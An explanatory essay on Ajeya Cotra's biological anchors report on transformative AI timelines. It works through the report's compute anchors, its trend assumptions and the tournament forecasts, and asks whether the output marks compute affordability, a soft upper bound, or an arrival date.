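# What the Biological Anchors Forecast Estimates: Affordable Compute, an Upper Bound or an Arrival Date

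## What the biological anchors report calculates

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training might take by using quantities from biology as anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Her central estimate was a year close to 2050. Some readers treat that year as the date when a project could buy enough computing power, some as a loose upper limit on when transformative AI arrives, and some as a forecast of the arrival itself. Others deny that the calculation sets any limit.

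Cotra labelled the report a draft and dated it July 2020. She released it as four linked Google documents, with a Python notebook and a set of spreadsheets, mainly to collect comments, and asked people not to share the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. The report grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but she stressed that the conclusions were her own and not the institutional view of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to the framework, Epoch AI counted over 200 pages with the appendices and suspected that few people had read them all. Part 1 sets out the framework and estimates how much computation the finished system would use to run. Part 2 covers training data, Part 3 the anchors, and Part 4 money, dates and objections.

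### Transformative AI, and the single model that stands in for it

Open Philanthropy had been using the word "transformative" in this sense since 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser defines the term as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy's AI grants were meant to help that transition go well, so it had an interest in when the transition would happen.

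Cotra counted software as transformative if it would speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy would then double in under three years instead of roughly 23. The software could have this effect by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by working as an automated scientist and engineer and quickly developing another technology that raised growth. Cotra thought that in either case it would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, a requirement that accounts for much of the estimated cost.

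The report models one of the many forms transformative AI might take, a single trained model running in a very large number of copies. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report, compared this model to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP. Unlike GPT-3, it would be general enough to set off the transition once people had deployed copies of it everywhere. She used the date when the computation to train such a model becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of transformative AI.

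Training is the expensive part. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, describes it as a massive amount of trial and error. A neural network starts in a random state, is shown an example, such as a photo of a dog or a cat, guesses which it is, and adjusts its internal wiring so that the right answer becomes a little more likely next time. After a million photos, it can tell dogs from cats. Every guess and adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a measure of speed. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

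One reason to base a forecast on compute, even though AI also needs data, ideas and researchers, is that people can measure compute. Another, from Epoch AI, is that researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern deep learning decades earlier, but those methods became competitive only when more computing power became available.

### Comparing a cost with a budget

For each year the model sets the cost of a training run against the most that any project could pay for it:

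> P(affordable by year Y) = P(requirement in 2020 terms ÷ algorithmic gain by Y ≤ spending in Y × FLOP per dollar in Y)

The left side of the inequality is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model in year Y. It starts from the 2020 compute requirement, which is the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so the report divides this requirement by the efficiency gained between 2020 and year Y. The right side is the budget in FLOP, which is the dollars some project would spend on one training run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys.

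For any given year, the compute budget is a single number, but the compute required to train a transformative model is a very wide probability distribution, because nobody knows how much is needed. The probability for year Y is the share of that distribution that lies below that year's budget, so it rises as the budget grows.

The calculation covers only the final training run. A project also has to pay for salaries, data and smaller trial runs.

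### The 2020 compute requirement and its six anchors

Most of the report is about estimating the requirement. Cotra took the human brain to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much. That gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. From the usual ratio of computation to size in existing networks, she inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the human brain.

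The cost of training such a model follows from a formula with three factors:

> Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second. KP^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, which grows with the number of parameters P. Cotra fitted the constant K and the exponent α to results from existing networks and took α to be about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is very short for a model learning to predict the next word of a text, but might be months for one learning to run a research project.

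Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. She argued for long horizons by analogy with evolution. A transformative model must learn new skills efficiently, but standard training algorithms learn far less efficiently than people do, so training would probably have to produce a model with a better learning procedure of its own. Natural selection did something like this for animals, and its feedback came once a generation. But she also described several possible shortcuts. For example, human overseers could reward steps that look promising without waiting for the result, or a model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, much as people do when they think through a decision in words.

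A longer horizon can make even a small model expensive to train. Suppose researchers wanted a model, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, that could master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. A person needs some hours of play, so Cotra set the horizon at one hour. The formula then gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. She found it unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on a model that plays games.

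Three of the six anchors apply the formula to the brain-sized model and differ only in the horizon, which is the amount of experience one data point takes. The horizon ranges from one second to about 17 minutes in the short-horizon neural network anchor, from about 17 minutes to about a week and a half in the medium-horizon anchor, and from about a week and a half to 32 years in the long-horizon anchor, where the median is about one year.

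The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed and a long horizon, but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, on the reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. The lifetime anchor replaces the formula with the computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra raised about a thousandfold because machine learning needs many more examples than a child does. The evolution anchor counts the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP/s over 10¹⁶ seconds.

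Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that the true minimum requirement is close to that anchor's estimate. She reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the estimates is enough.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
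| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these suffices | (no estimate) | 10% |

The weights are judgements, and she presented them that way. She set them partly by starting with the largest estimate and working down. Evolution used so much computation, in her view, that she gave a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough. By her numbers, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolutionary history, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She gave 80% to the long-horizon anchor or anything requiring less computation, and regarded that anchor as the naive default, erring on the side of caution. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because some of the shortcuts seemed likely to work, though perhaps not well enough to reduce the horizon to minutes.

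Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost only somewhat more than AlphaStar, some rich company would probably have trained one already, or at least have earned a great deal of money on the way. For the same reason, she cut all probability below 10²³ FLOP from the anchors' distributions and discounted the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with the discount shrinking towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and very little of the others'.

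In the 10% of cases where no anchor suffices, Cotra assumes that transformative AI does not come this century, which caps the final curve at 90%. She called this assumption somewhat conservative.

No one could have bought anywhere near this much compute in 2020. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the median estimate for the medium-horizon anchor would cost $300,000 trillion. Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days to months per try would cost a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. The rest of the model covers how the gap between the cost and the available money closes.

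### Algorithms, prices and spending

Three trends close it, and Cotra gave them much less of her time than the anchors. Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the values from Part 4 along with the reasons for them. (The XPT was a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022.)

For algorithmic progress, the main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained a series of image-recognition networks to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, a landmark network. By 2019, this took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that many researchers can work directly on a well-defined image benchmark, but nobody can tune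 a transformative model that does not exist yet, so the savings would have to come from other work. She also capped the total gain separately for each anchor, because there is less room for improvement if an anchor already implies a model that needs little computation. She said she had thought about this input the least of the four.

Cotra forecast that the price of a FLOP would halve every 2.5 years. Epoch AI notes that she expected the improvement to level off after a factor of a million. She trusted the forecast until about 2040 and found the later years unclear. She considered these hardware numbers the most likely of all her numbers to be "knowably mistaken", because specialists write detailed forecasts of chip performance and she had not read them.

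According to Hadshar, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required the largest budget to double about every six months. She then projected that it would double roughly every two years, reaching $100 billion by 2040. She thought companies could afford this, since Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and a firm of that size might borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project. In the long run, she capped spending on one run at about 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow at 3% a year. She compared this cap with spending on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's American GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

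### The year 2050, worked through

A simplified calculation for 2050 assumes that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this figure doubles every 2.5 years. It also assumes that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2.5 years, which is within the range for the different anchors. It sets spending at the cap of 1% of American GDP. That was about $233 billion in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, and 3% annual growth would raise it to about $550 billion by 2050, which the calculation rounds down to $500 billion.

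Thirty years hold twelve periods of 2.5 years, and twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096.

- FLOP per dollar in 2050: 10¹⁷ × 4,096 ≈ 4 × 10²⁰
- FLOP the project can buy: 4 × 10²⁰ × 5 × 10¹¹ dollars ≈ 2 × 10³²
- The same in 2020 terms, with better algorithms: 2 × 10³² × 4,096 ≈ 8 × 10³⁵

The last line counts algorithmic progress as an increase in the compute budget instead of a reduction in the compute required. This doesn't change the result, but it makes the budget easy to compare with the anchors. In 2050, a project could do what would have taken 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020.

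The three neural network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. Their medians run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, and the 2050 budget is within that range. The budget is about 80,000 times the short-horizon median and nearly 30 times the medium-horizon median. The long-horizon median is about 120 times the budget, and the evolution anchor is about 100,000 times the budget.

Each anchor is a distribution spread over many orders of magnitude, so adding up the weights of the anchors whose medians the budget exceeds (65%) would not give the probability. A budget 30 times the medium-horizon median covers more than half of that anchor's distribution, but far from all of it, and a budget well below the long-horizon median still covers some of the lower compute requirements in that anchor's distribution.

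The same calculation for 2025, with $1 billion to spend, gives under 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, below the median of every anchor. Between 2025 and 2050 the compute budget grows about 500-millionfold. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000, better algorithms for another 1,000 and higher spending for 500, so no single factor accounts for most of the growth.

Unlike this calculation, Cotra's spreadsheet caps all three trends, so prices and algorithms improve more slowly as they near their limits. It also gives the anchors different halving times. These details matter over thirty years. For example, with a halving time of 3.5 years instead of 2.5, the algorithmic gain by 2050 is about 380, less than a tenth of the 4,096 above.

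### The output

According to Epoch AI's figures, Cotra's best-guess inputs give a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 that some project could pay for the final training run of a transformative model. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and does not reach 90% this century.

The median is the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. It may not be the most likely single year, and it is not the earliest possible one. The model's median is 2052, and it is for affordability alone. Cotra rounded it to 2050 when she gave a date for the arrival of transformative AI.

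## Reading the output as the date when enough computing power is affordable

Cotra wrote that the model estimates the probability that some AI project could obtain the computation needed to train a transformative model, if algorithms, prices and spending stay on a business-as-usual path. She added that it is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, quoted the passage in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), a response to a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Karnofsky regarded the report as a tool for informing a forecast and thought Yudkowsky had treated it as the whole forecast.

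The model's design also supports the literal reading. Its spreadsheet is titled "When required computation may be affordable" and has no input for the supply of training data, the time that testing takes or the law. On this reading, 2052 is the year by which there is an even chance that somebody could pay for the final training run, and anyone who wants an arrival date has to add their own assumptions. Cotra made a similar point to one early reader, replying that it took some judgement to turn the model's curve into probabilities of transformative AI, because computation might not be the only bottleneck and there might be other routes.

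### How little "affordable" requires

A training run can count as affordable even if nobody ever pays for it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the draft in 2020, thought Cotra's spending figures, and her arguments for them, were closer to an upper limit on spending than a prediction of it. His example was the $1 billion run she expected by 2025. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, this run would imply a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's annual research and development budget when he wrote. He didn't rule out such a project, but he didn't expect it.

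If Shah was right, the model's date is too early for a training run that anyone would pay for, though perhaps not by much. In the simplified calculation for 2050, the amount a dollar can achieve doubles every 15 months through cheaper hardware and better algorithms. A project willing to spend only a tenth of the assumed maximum could therefore afford the run about four years later, and one willing to spend a hundredth could afford it about eight years later.

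The buyers would also have to decide without knowing how much computation they needed. In the median year, a project that spent as much as it could, by then several hundred billion dollars, would have an even chance of buying too little. Results from smaller runs would give the buyers some idea of their odds, but a company might still turn down a project that would have succeeded, and the affordability date would then pass without anyone noticing.

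Cotra estimated that the total cost of an AI project in 2020 was 10 to 100 times the cost of its final training run, and expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive. Her spending cap allows for this. She assumed a national project costing 1% of GDP a year for five years, with a fifth of the total going to the final run, so she capped spending on that run at 1% of one year's GDP. By the same ratio, the $500 billion run in the 2050 calculation implies a project costing about $2.5 trillion.

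The forecast includes the cost of the work before the final training run, but not the time it takes. A project that can afford the final run may still need years of trial runs first. The final run also takes time. Cotra expected long-horizon training to work only if the model being trained took thousands of steps a second, because training would otherwise take too long. A person's pace would be somewhere between one step every ten seconds and ten steps a second.

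Even the probability of affordability assumes that nothing disrupts the trends. Some of the forecasters whose arguments Hadshar collected thought that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could raise the price of computing. The 2052 median assumes business as usual, so it doesn't account for a shock like that, or for an investment boom that pushes spending above the assumed path.

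### What "2020 techniques" means

Cotra's definition refers to training with contemporary machine learning methods, and her central estimate is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. Here 2020 is a base year, as in "2020 dollars", and she expects algorithms to keep improving after it. For example, the medium-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms halve that requirement every 2.5 years, a project in 2050 would need about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train the same model.

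The comments under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* contain an example of the confusion. One commenter argued that we should expect new network designs and training methods far more efficient than today's. Another pointed out that the framework already assumes algorithms will keep improving and extrapolates the pace. If they improve faster than Cotra assumed, the affordability date comes earlier, and a user can change one number to see how much earlier.

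Cotra needed a base year because any comparison between machines and brains depends on when the machines were built. On the AXRP podcast, she said that human designs tend to be worse than evolution's but keep improving. A camera, for example, has less resolution than an eye for its size and cost, but the gap shrinks every year. She guessed that network designs in 2020 were a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She then took off one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which left the report's factor of ten. Without a factor tied to a date, an estimate anchored to the brain would have been the same in 1980 as in 2020, despite forty years of research.

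The calculation does hold the route fixed, so a cheaper one could bring transformative AI before the affordability date.

### Why arrival could come later

When Filan asked about the proxy, Cotra said that data and environments might not be ready even if a project could afford the computation and knew how to train the model. An environment is the setting, often simulated, in which a model acts and gets feedback, such as a video game. Karnofsky is blunter, writing in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method "acts as if" computing power were the only major blocker, and that it probably isn't.

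How hard the data would be to get depends on the horizon. Cotra's formula implies at least ten trillion data points for the brain-sized model. If each one is a word or part of a word, as in GPT-3's training, the model needs more than thirty times the 300 billion that GPT-3 saw, which is a large but not absurd amount of text. If each one takes a year of experience, the model needs at least ten trillion years of experience, which is more than anyone could record from human life.

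For this case, Cotra imagined a population of AI agents that compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The agents would have to run much faster than real time, so people could supply only a tiny part of the feedback. The affordability date doesn't include the time needed to design those worlds. Simulating them also takes computation, though Cotra thought the agents would probably use more. She was less sure of this if the training had to repeat evolution.

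Karnofsky's lay summary describes the difficulty as arranging the trial and error. A model can practise predicting the next word billions of times because the right answer is already in the text. Giving a model millions of attempts at running a research programme is much less straightforward, and Karnofsky allows that it may be prohibitively difficult. He also considers it possible that models cannot learn some tasks by trial and error, however much computation they get. In that case, the affordability date could pass without transformative AI following. Cotra's 10% probability that no anchor suffices covers part of this possibility.

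More ordinary problems could also cause delays. Turning a rough plan into a concrete one usually reveals problems, such as a model that is unreliable outside its training data or a scaling trend that stops holding. Shah added that developers would need to make the system safe and dependable before they could earn money from it, and that a public backlash might delay its use. If these challenges had been his only disagreement with Cotra, he would have moved her date of 2052 to 2055 or 2060. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a collapse in funding could also stall AI research altogether.

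Cotra expected such delays to matter most in the near term. She thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in a year like 2025, because even a project with enough computing power would have only a few years to assemble datasets, test the system for robustness and satisfy regulators. A project that can first afford its training run in 2050 will have had decades to prepare. For dates as late as 2075, she expected the model to understate the chance, because by then people would probably have found another route. She adjusted the early dates only modestly. The model gives a 10% chance that enough computing power will be affordable by 2031, and she told a reader that the date for a 10% chance of transformative AI lay somewhere between 2031 and 2036.

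Karnofsky used the same argument about 2036, which was 15 years away when he wrote. He thought 15 years might not be enough to put together the right data and environments, even with plenty of computing power. This was one of his reasons for having little sympathy with anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reran the forecast with his own inputs. His best guess for the median affordability date was 2036, which he stressed was only the date when someone could train the model. He guessed that a project might take another zero to four years to engineer the model, train it and have a transformative effect on the economy. That period extends beyond arrival as Cotra defined it, because she assumed profitable use in her definition, so the years businesses spend adopting the software come after arrival.

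Four years is small compared with the uncertainty in the model. The estimates of the compute requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude, and Cotra told Filan that the errors from factors outside the model were considerable but probably smaller than that. This is reasonable for delays that eventually end, but less reassuring if the obstacle is a task that models cannot learn, because the gap between affordability and arrival could then be any length.

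Cotra herself relied in one place on transformative AI arriving soon after enough computing power becomes affordable. She discounted the lowest compute requirements because no company had already trained a transformative model. But if collecting the training data takes a decade, the absence of transformative AI in 2020 is weak evidence about how much compute a company could have afforded in 2019.

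She reasoned similarly in her video-game example, where she explicitly assumed that data was not the bottleneck. Readers who expect long delays should therefore restore some of the probability she removed from the low end, which would make the date of affordability earlier but leave the date of arrival late. This would change the curve only slightly, because her discount removed only about 3.5 percentage points in all, although the lifetime anchor's low weight is based on the same argument.

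### Whether money can buy the data

The most detailed argument about delay took place in the comments under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. A commenter called greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language systems, thought the treatment of data was the weakest part of Cotra's report. He considered GPT-3 a lucky case because it learned by predicting the next word, and plenty of written text already existed to train it on. If that approach stopped working, it would be unclear what to train models on with extra computing power. He argued that a real forecast would have to estimate what data and environments a transformative model needs, and he doubted that anyone knew. The only upper limit he could offer was the whole history of the Earth since life began.

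The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a company can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on the computation for one run could spend a tenth as much on employing 2,000 trained people for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect data. He also argued that general intelligence does not require a huge amount of data, since a child develops it from ordinary life, books and conversation. Anyone still worried about data could raise the 10% weight that Cotra's spreadsheet gives to the possibility that no amount of computation is enough. Kokotajlo took about half of that 10% to cover data problems already, and invited greghb to raise the total to 25%.

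That last suggestion works arithmetically, but it changes what the output means. If a user raises the 10% because of missing data, the curve covers both computation and data. It is then closer to an arrival forecast and no longer gives the date when enough computing power is affordable.

greghb replied that Kokotajlo's examples suffered from selection bias. Companies do pay for translated sentences and labelled videos, but those are familiar examples because they are the easy cases. Nobody knew how to write down data that contained the skills needed for a transformative task, and he had seen almost no progress on this in his own field in ten years. He did not accept the comparison with children either, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas Cotra's model starts as an untrained network. He was also unsure how much a model could learn from text alone.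 Physics textbooks have the answers at the back, so a model that could do the exercises would predict those pages better, but he doubted that GPT-3 was learning any physics.

Karnofsky later agreed with greghb on most of the specific points. He called data and environments "plausible as a major blocker", thought Cotra's report would have been much stronger if it had covered them more fully, and found the objection better than the ones Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still found Cotra's dates reasonable. He argued that computing power was the scarce input at the time, and that once it became plentiful, companies would put their money and attention into whatever was scarce next. He thought they would have decades to do this. The internet already held an enormous record of human activity, and companies could add to it by paying people to let them record their work or by designing products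 that collect data. He thought science and engineering were especially suitable for this, because so much of that work is done on computers. If none of that worked, developers could have AI systems compete with one another, which would need little human data but a great deal of computation.

Both sides were partly guessing about how capable these models could become by training on text, and greghb's pessimism about that has proved less accurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra's report was right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep improving as developers give them more computation and data. Karnofsky's argument also matters for the literal reading, because if money flows to the next bottleneck once computing power is cheap, much of the work on data may start only when the affordability date is near. Some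 delay after that date is then likely, even if the data problems can be solved.

### A tournament that asked about inputs and arrival

One set of forecasters gave both inputs for calculating an affordability date and a direct estimate of the arrival date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and 80 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. Three questions corresponded roughly to inputs in Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar entered the median answers in Cotra's spreadsheet.

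| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double afterwards | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the probability that some project could afford the final run by 2050 from about 46% to 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to 60%. The median date moves from the early 2050s to about 2090. It is around 2065 with the superforecasters' most optimistic inputs and later than 2100 with their most pessimistic ones. The experts' median inputs gave similar results, although their most optimistic ones gave a 51% probability by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's.

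The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. For instance, the organisers asked about the retail price of widely used chips, while Cotra counted bulk discounts and savings specific to machine learning. The question on algorithms covered only image recognition, where she expected faster progress than for a transformative model. Hadshar lowered the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress to allow for this, and the results barely changed.

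The organisers surveyed participants after the tournament, and the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that someone could afford to train it by then, which is more than nine times as high.

The 35% is only partly based on the superforecasters' forecasts, so it is weaker support for keeping affordability and arrival apart than it looks. The tournament had no question on how much computation transformative AI requires, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for that input, to which the model is most sensitive. Judging by the participants' comments, Hadshar thought they were unlikely to have accepted that distribution. Someone who believes that the true requirement is far higher than Cotra's, or that no amount of computation would be enough, will also put arrival by 2070 at a few per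 cent. Such a person disagrees with Cotra about the cost of the training run and need not expect any delay between affording it and having the AI.

The survey also used a different definition of arrival. It defined transformative AI as AI that causes world output in some year to exceed its previous record by more than 15%. This is a lower rate than Cotra's 30%, but the growth has to happen, whereas her definition requires only that the software could produce it. Many superforecasters seem to have doubted the step from capability to growth in particular. They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be either artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation brought about by AI. So part of the gap between 35% and 3.75% comes from doubt that very capable machines would make the economy grow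 that fast.

The answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave AI-driven growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070, but when asked separately about growth above 15% from any cause, they gave it only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts' answers were more inconsistent, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. These probabilities are too small and too inconsistent to support a precise estimate of any gap.

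The worst problem is the superforecasters' spending forecast, which put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million by the end of 2024. They stopped updating in October 2022, and according to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimates already showed in 2023 that the figure was too low. Many of them had multiplied the cost of recent runs, which one team put at a stable $10 million or so, by a modest factor. Their doubling time implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, less than a thousandth of the cost on Cotra's path. Their hardware forecast also failed early, when Epoch AI's estimate fell outside their 90% range. Cotra's hardware forecast missed too, but by less, and her forecast of $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 was still far above the cost of the most expensive known run in 2023.

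Slow growth in spending accounts for more of the difference between Cotra's dates and the superforecasters' than any other input, so the median of 2090 depends most on their spending forecast, which had proved wrong within months. Correcting it would raise the 35%. It might well raise the 3.75% too, because people who expect nobody to spend more than $300 million on a training run in 2050 have a simple reason to think that transformative AI is far off. To the extent that this was their reason, they expected transformative AI to arrive late because they expected the computing power to become affordable late, and we can learn little from the survey about how long after affordability it would arrive.

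## Reading the output as a soft upper bound on arrival

A project that can afford its training run may still face years of delay. But the affordability date applies to only one way of building transformative AI, which is to train a single big model. This method is expensive, and Epoch AI describes it as "an unusually brute-force approach to AI". If researchers can also build transformative AI more cheaply, the affordability date is a soft upper bound on its arrival date. On this reading, an even chance that a project can afford the big model by 2052 means roughly an even chance, or better, of transformative AI by then.

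### Three premises

The argument comes from Cotra's discussion of what would follow if people developed transformative AI by a different path from the one she modelled.

1. The big-model route would work, so a project that trained a large enough model with enough computation would get a transformative one.
2. By year Y, some project can afford that much computation.
3. Once a project can afford the big-model route, somebody takes it, unless somebody has already built transformative AI more cheaply.

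Transformative AI therefore arrives by about year Y.

Cotra based the first premise on the theoretical feasibility of local search, improving a system through many small changes, as natural selection did and as neural network training does. Yudkowsky denies this premise, and without it the affordability date sets no upper bound on arrival. The second premise is what her model estimates. She stated the third cautiously, writing that by then it is "plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route".

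Reading the forecast as a soft upper bound doesn't require deep learning to stay dominant. If researchers find a better method in 2035, transformative AI comes sooner and the bound still holds. Karnofsky stressed this in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* because much of Yudkowsky's critique attacked the assumption that developers will keep using today's methods. Yudkowsky thought that if human-level AI came in 2040, it would come through methods nobody yet knew. That view is compatible with an upper bound, though the bound may be loose if he is right.

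Cotra concluded that her figures should underestimate the probability of transformative AI if the big-model route is possible and if she had correctly estimated the probability of affording it in each year. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that the figures were underestimates, partly for this reason and partly because they considered the anchors that require less compute more likely than she did.

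Cotra's weights already allow for some other routes, though. When she weighted each anchor, she assumed that, besides the route she had described, there were many unknown ways to solve a transformative task at about the same level of difficulty. Adding a generous allowance for unknown routes to her curve may therefore count some of them twice.

### Routes that cost less

The model already includes steady algorithmic progress, so better algorithms would reduce the compute needed below its estimates only if the improvement were larger or of a different kind. In his lay summary, Karnofsky suggests, for example, that developers might program the parts of a task that they can specify step by step and train a network only for the rest. They might also get meta-learning to work, which means training a system to be good at being trained. In his bounding essay, he adds a design inspired by neuroscience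 that learns with less trial and error. But he saw no particular reason to expect an entirely new paradigm within 15 years, and he thought it a mistake to be confident that one would dominate by 2040.

Many specialised systems might also do the work of one general model. Cotra considered a transition spread across a broad range of technologies, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which came from many interacting inventions. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also calls it plausible that narrow programs could together drastically change the world before any single general system exists.

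Under Cotra's formula, splitting the work among smaller models greatly reduces training compute. The computation a model performs per second grows in proportion to its size, and the number of data points it needs grows as its size to the power 0.8, so training compute grows as size to the power 1.8. A model a tenth as large needs about 1/63 as much training compute. Ten of them together need about a sixth as much as the large one, and even less if each learns tasks with quicker feedback.

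This is close to what Karnofsky expected. He guessed that narrow systems would first prove valuable at a few tasks, which would attract money and generate data about how people work with AI. The systems would then gradually broaden until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology to be transformative. He did not expect a single "master run" in which one model learned the hardest tasks by blind trial and error.

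In his summary of the draft, Rohin Shah raises the related possibility of models with uneven abilities. A model that learned new skills less efficiently than Cotra required would cost less to train. If it was far better than any person at designing chips or drugs, it might still transform the economy while people did the remaining work.

Weaker AI could also make the big training run affordable before the date Cotra's model gives. Karnofsky pointed out that systems well short of transformative might earn a lot of money, or help researchers make computing cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Developers could then train larger models, which would earn more money and help more with research. Cotra's business-as-usual trends leave out this feedback loop.

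### What delays and cheaper routes do to the probability

Arrival depends on whichever route gets there first:

> arrival date = min(affordability date + delay, date of any cheaper route)

If transformative AI arrived without delay once the compute to train it became affordable, the affordability date would be a strict upper bound on arrival. Any delay makes the bound soft, because transformative AI can then arrive before that date only if there is a cheaper way to build it.

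If transformative AI always arrives no later than the date when the training run becomes affordable, the model's probability of affordability by a given year is a lower bound on the probability of arrival by that year. Every scenario in which the run is affordable by 2050 is also one in which transformative AI has arrived by then, and it may have arrived in some other scenarios too. The probability of arrival by 2050 would therefore be at least the model's 47%, and the median arrival date would be 2052 or earlier.

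An illustrative case shows how much cheaper routes must contribute once there is a delay. Assume a 46% chance that some project can afford the big-model run by 2050, a 40% chance that one can by 2045, and a delay of exactly five years. The big-model route then delivers by 2050 only if the run is affordable by 2045, which has a probability of 40%. If a cheaper route has a probability *c* of succeeding by 2050, independently of the big-model route, then:

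> P(arrival by 2050) = 1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − *c*)

| Chance of a cheaper route by 2050 | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 30% | 58% |

At 5%, the cheaper route doesn't make up for the delay, so the 46% overstates the chance of arrival. The two balance at 10%, which is a modest requirement for thirty years of research.

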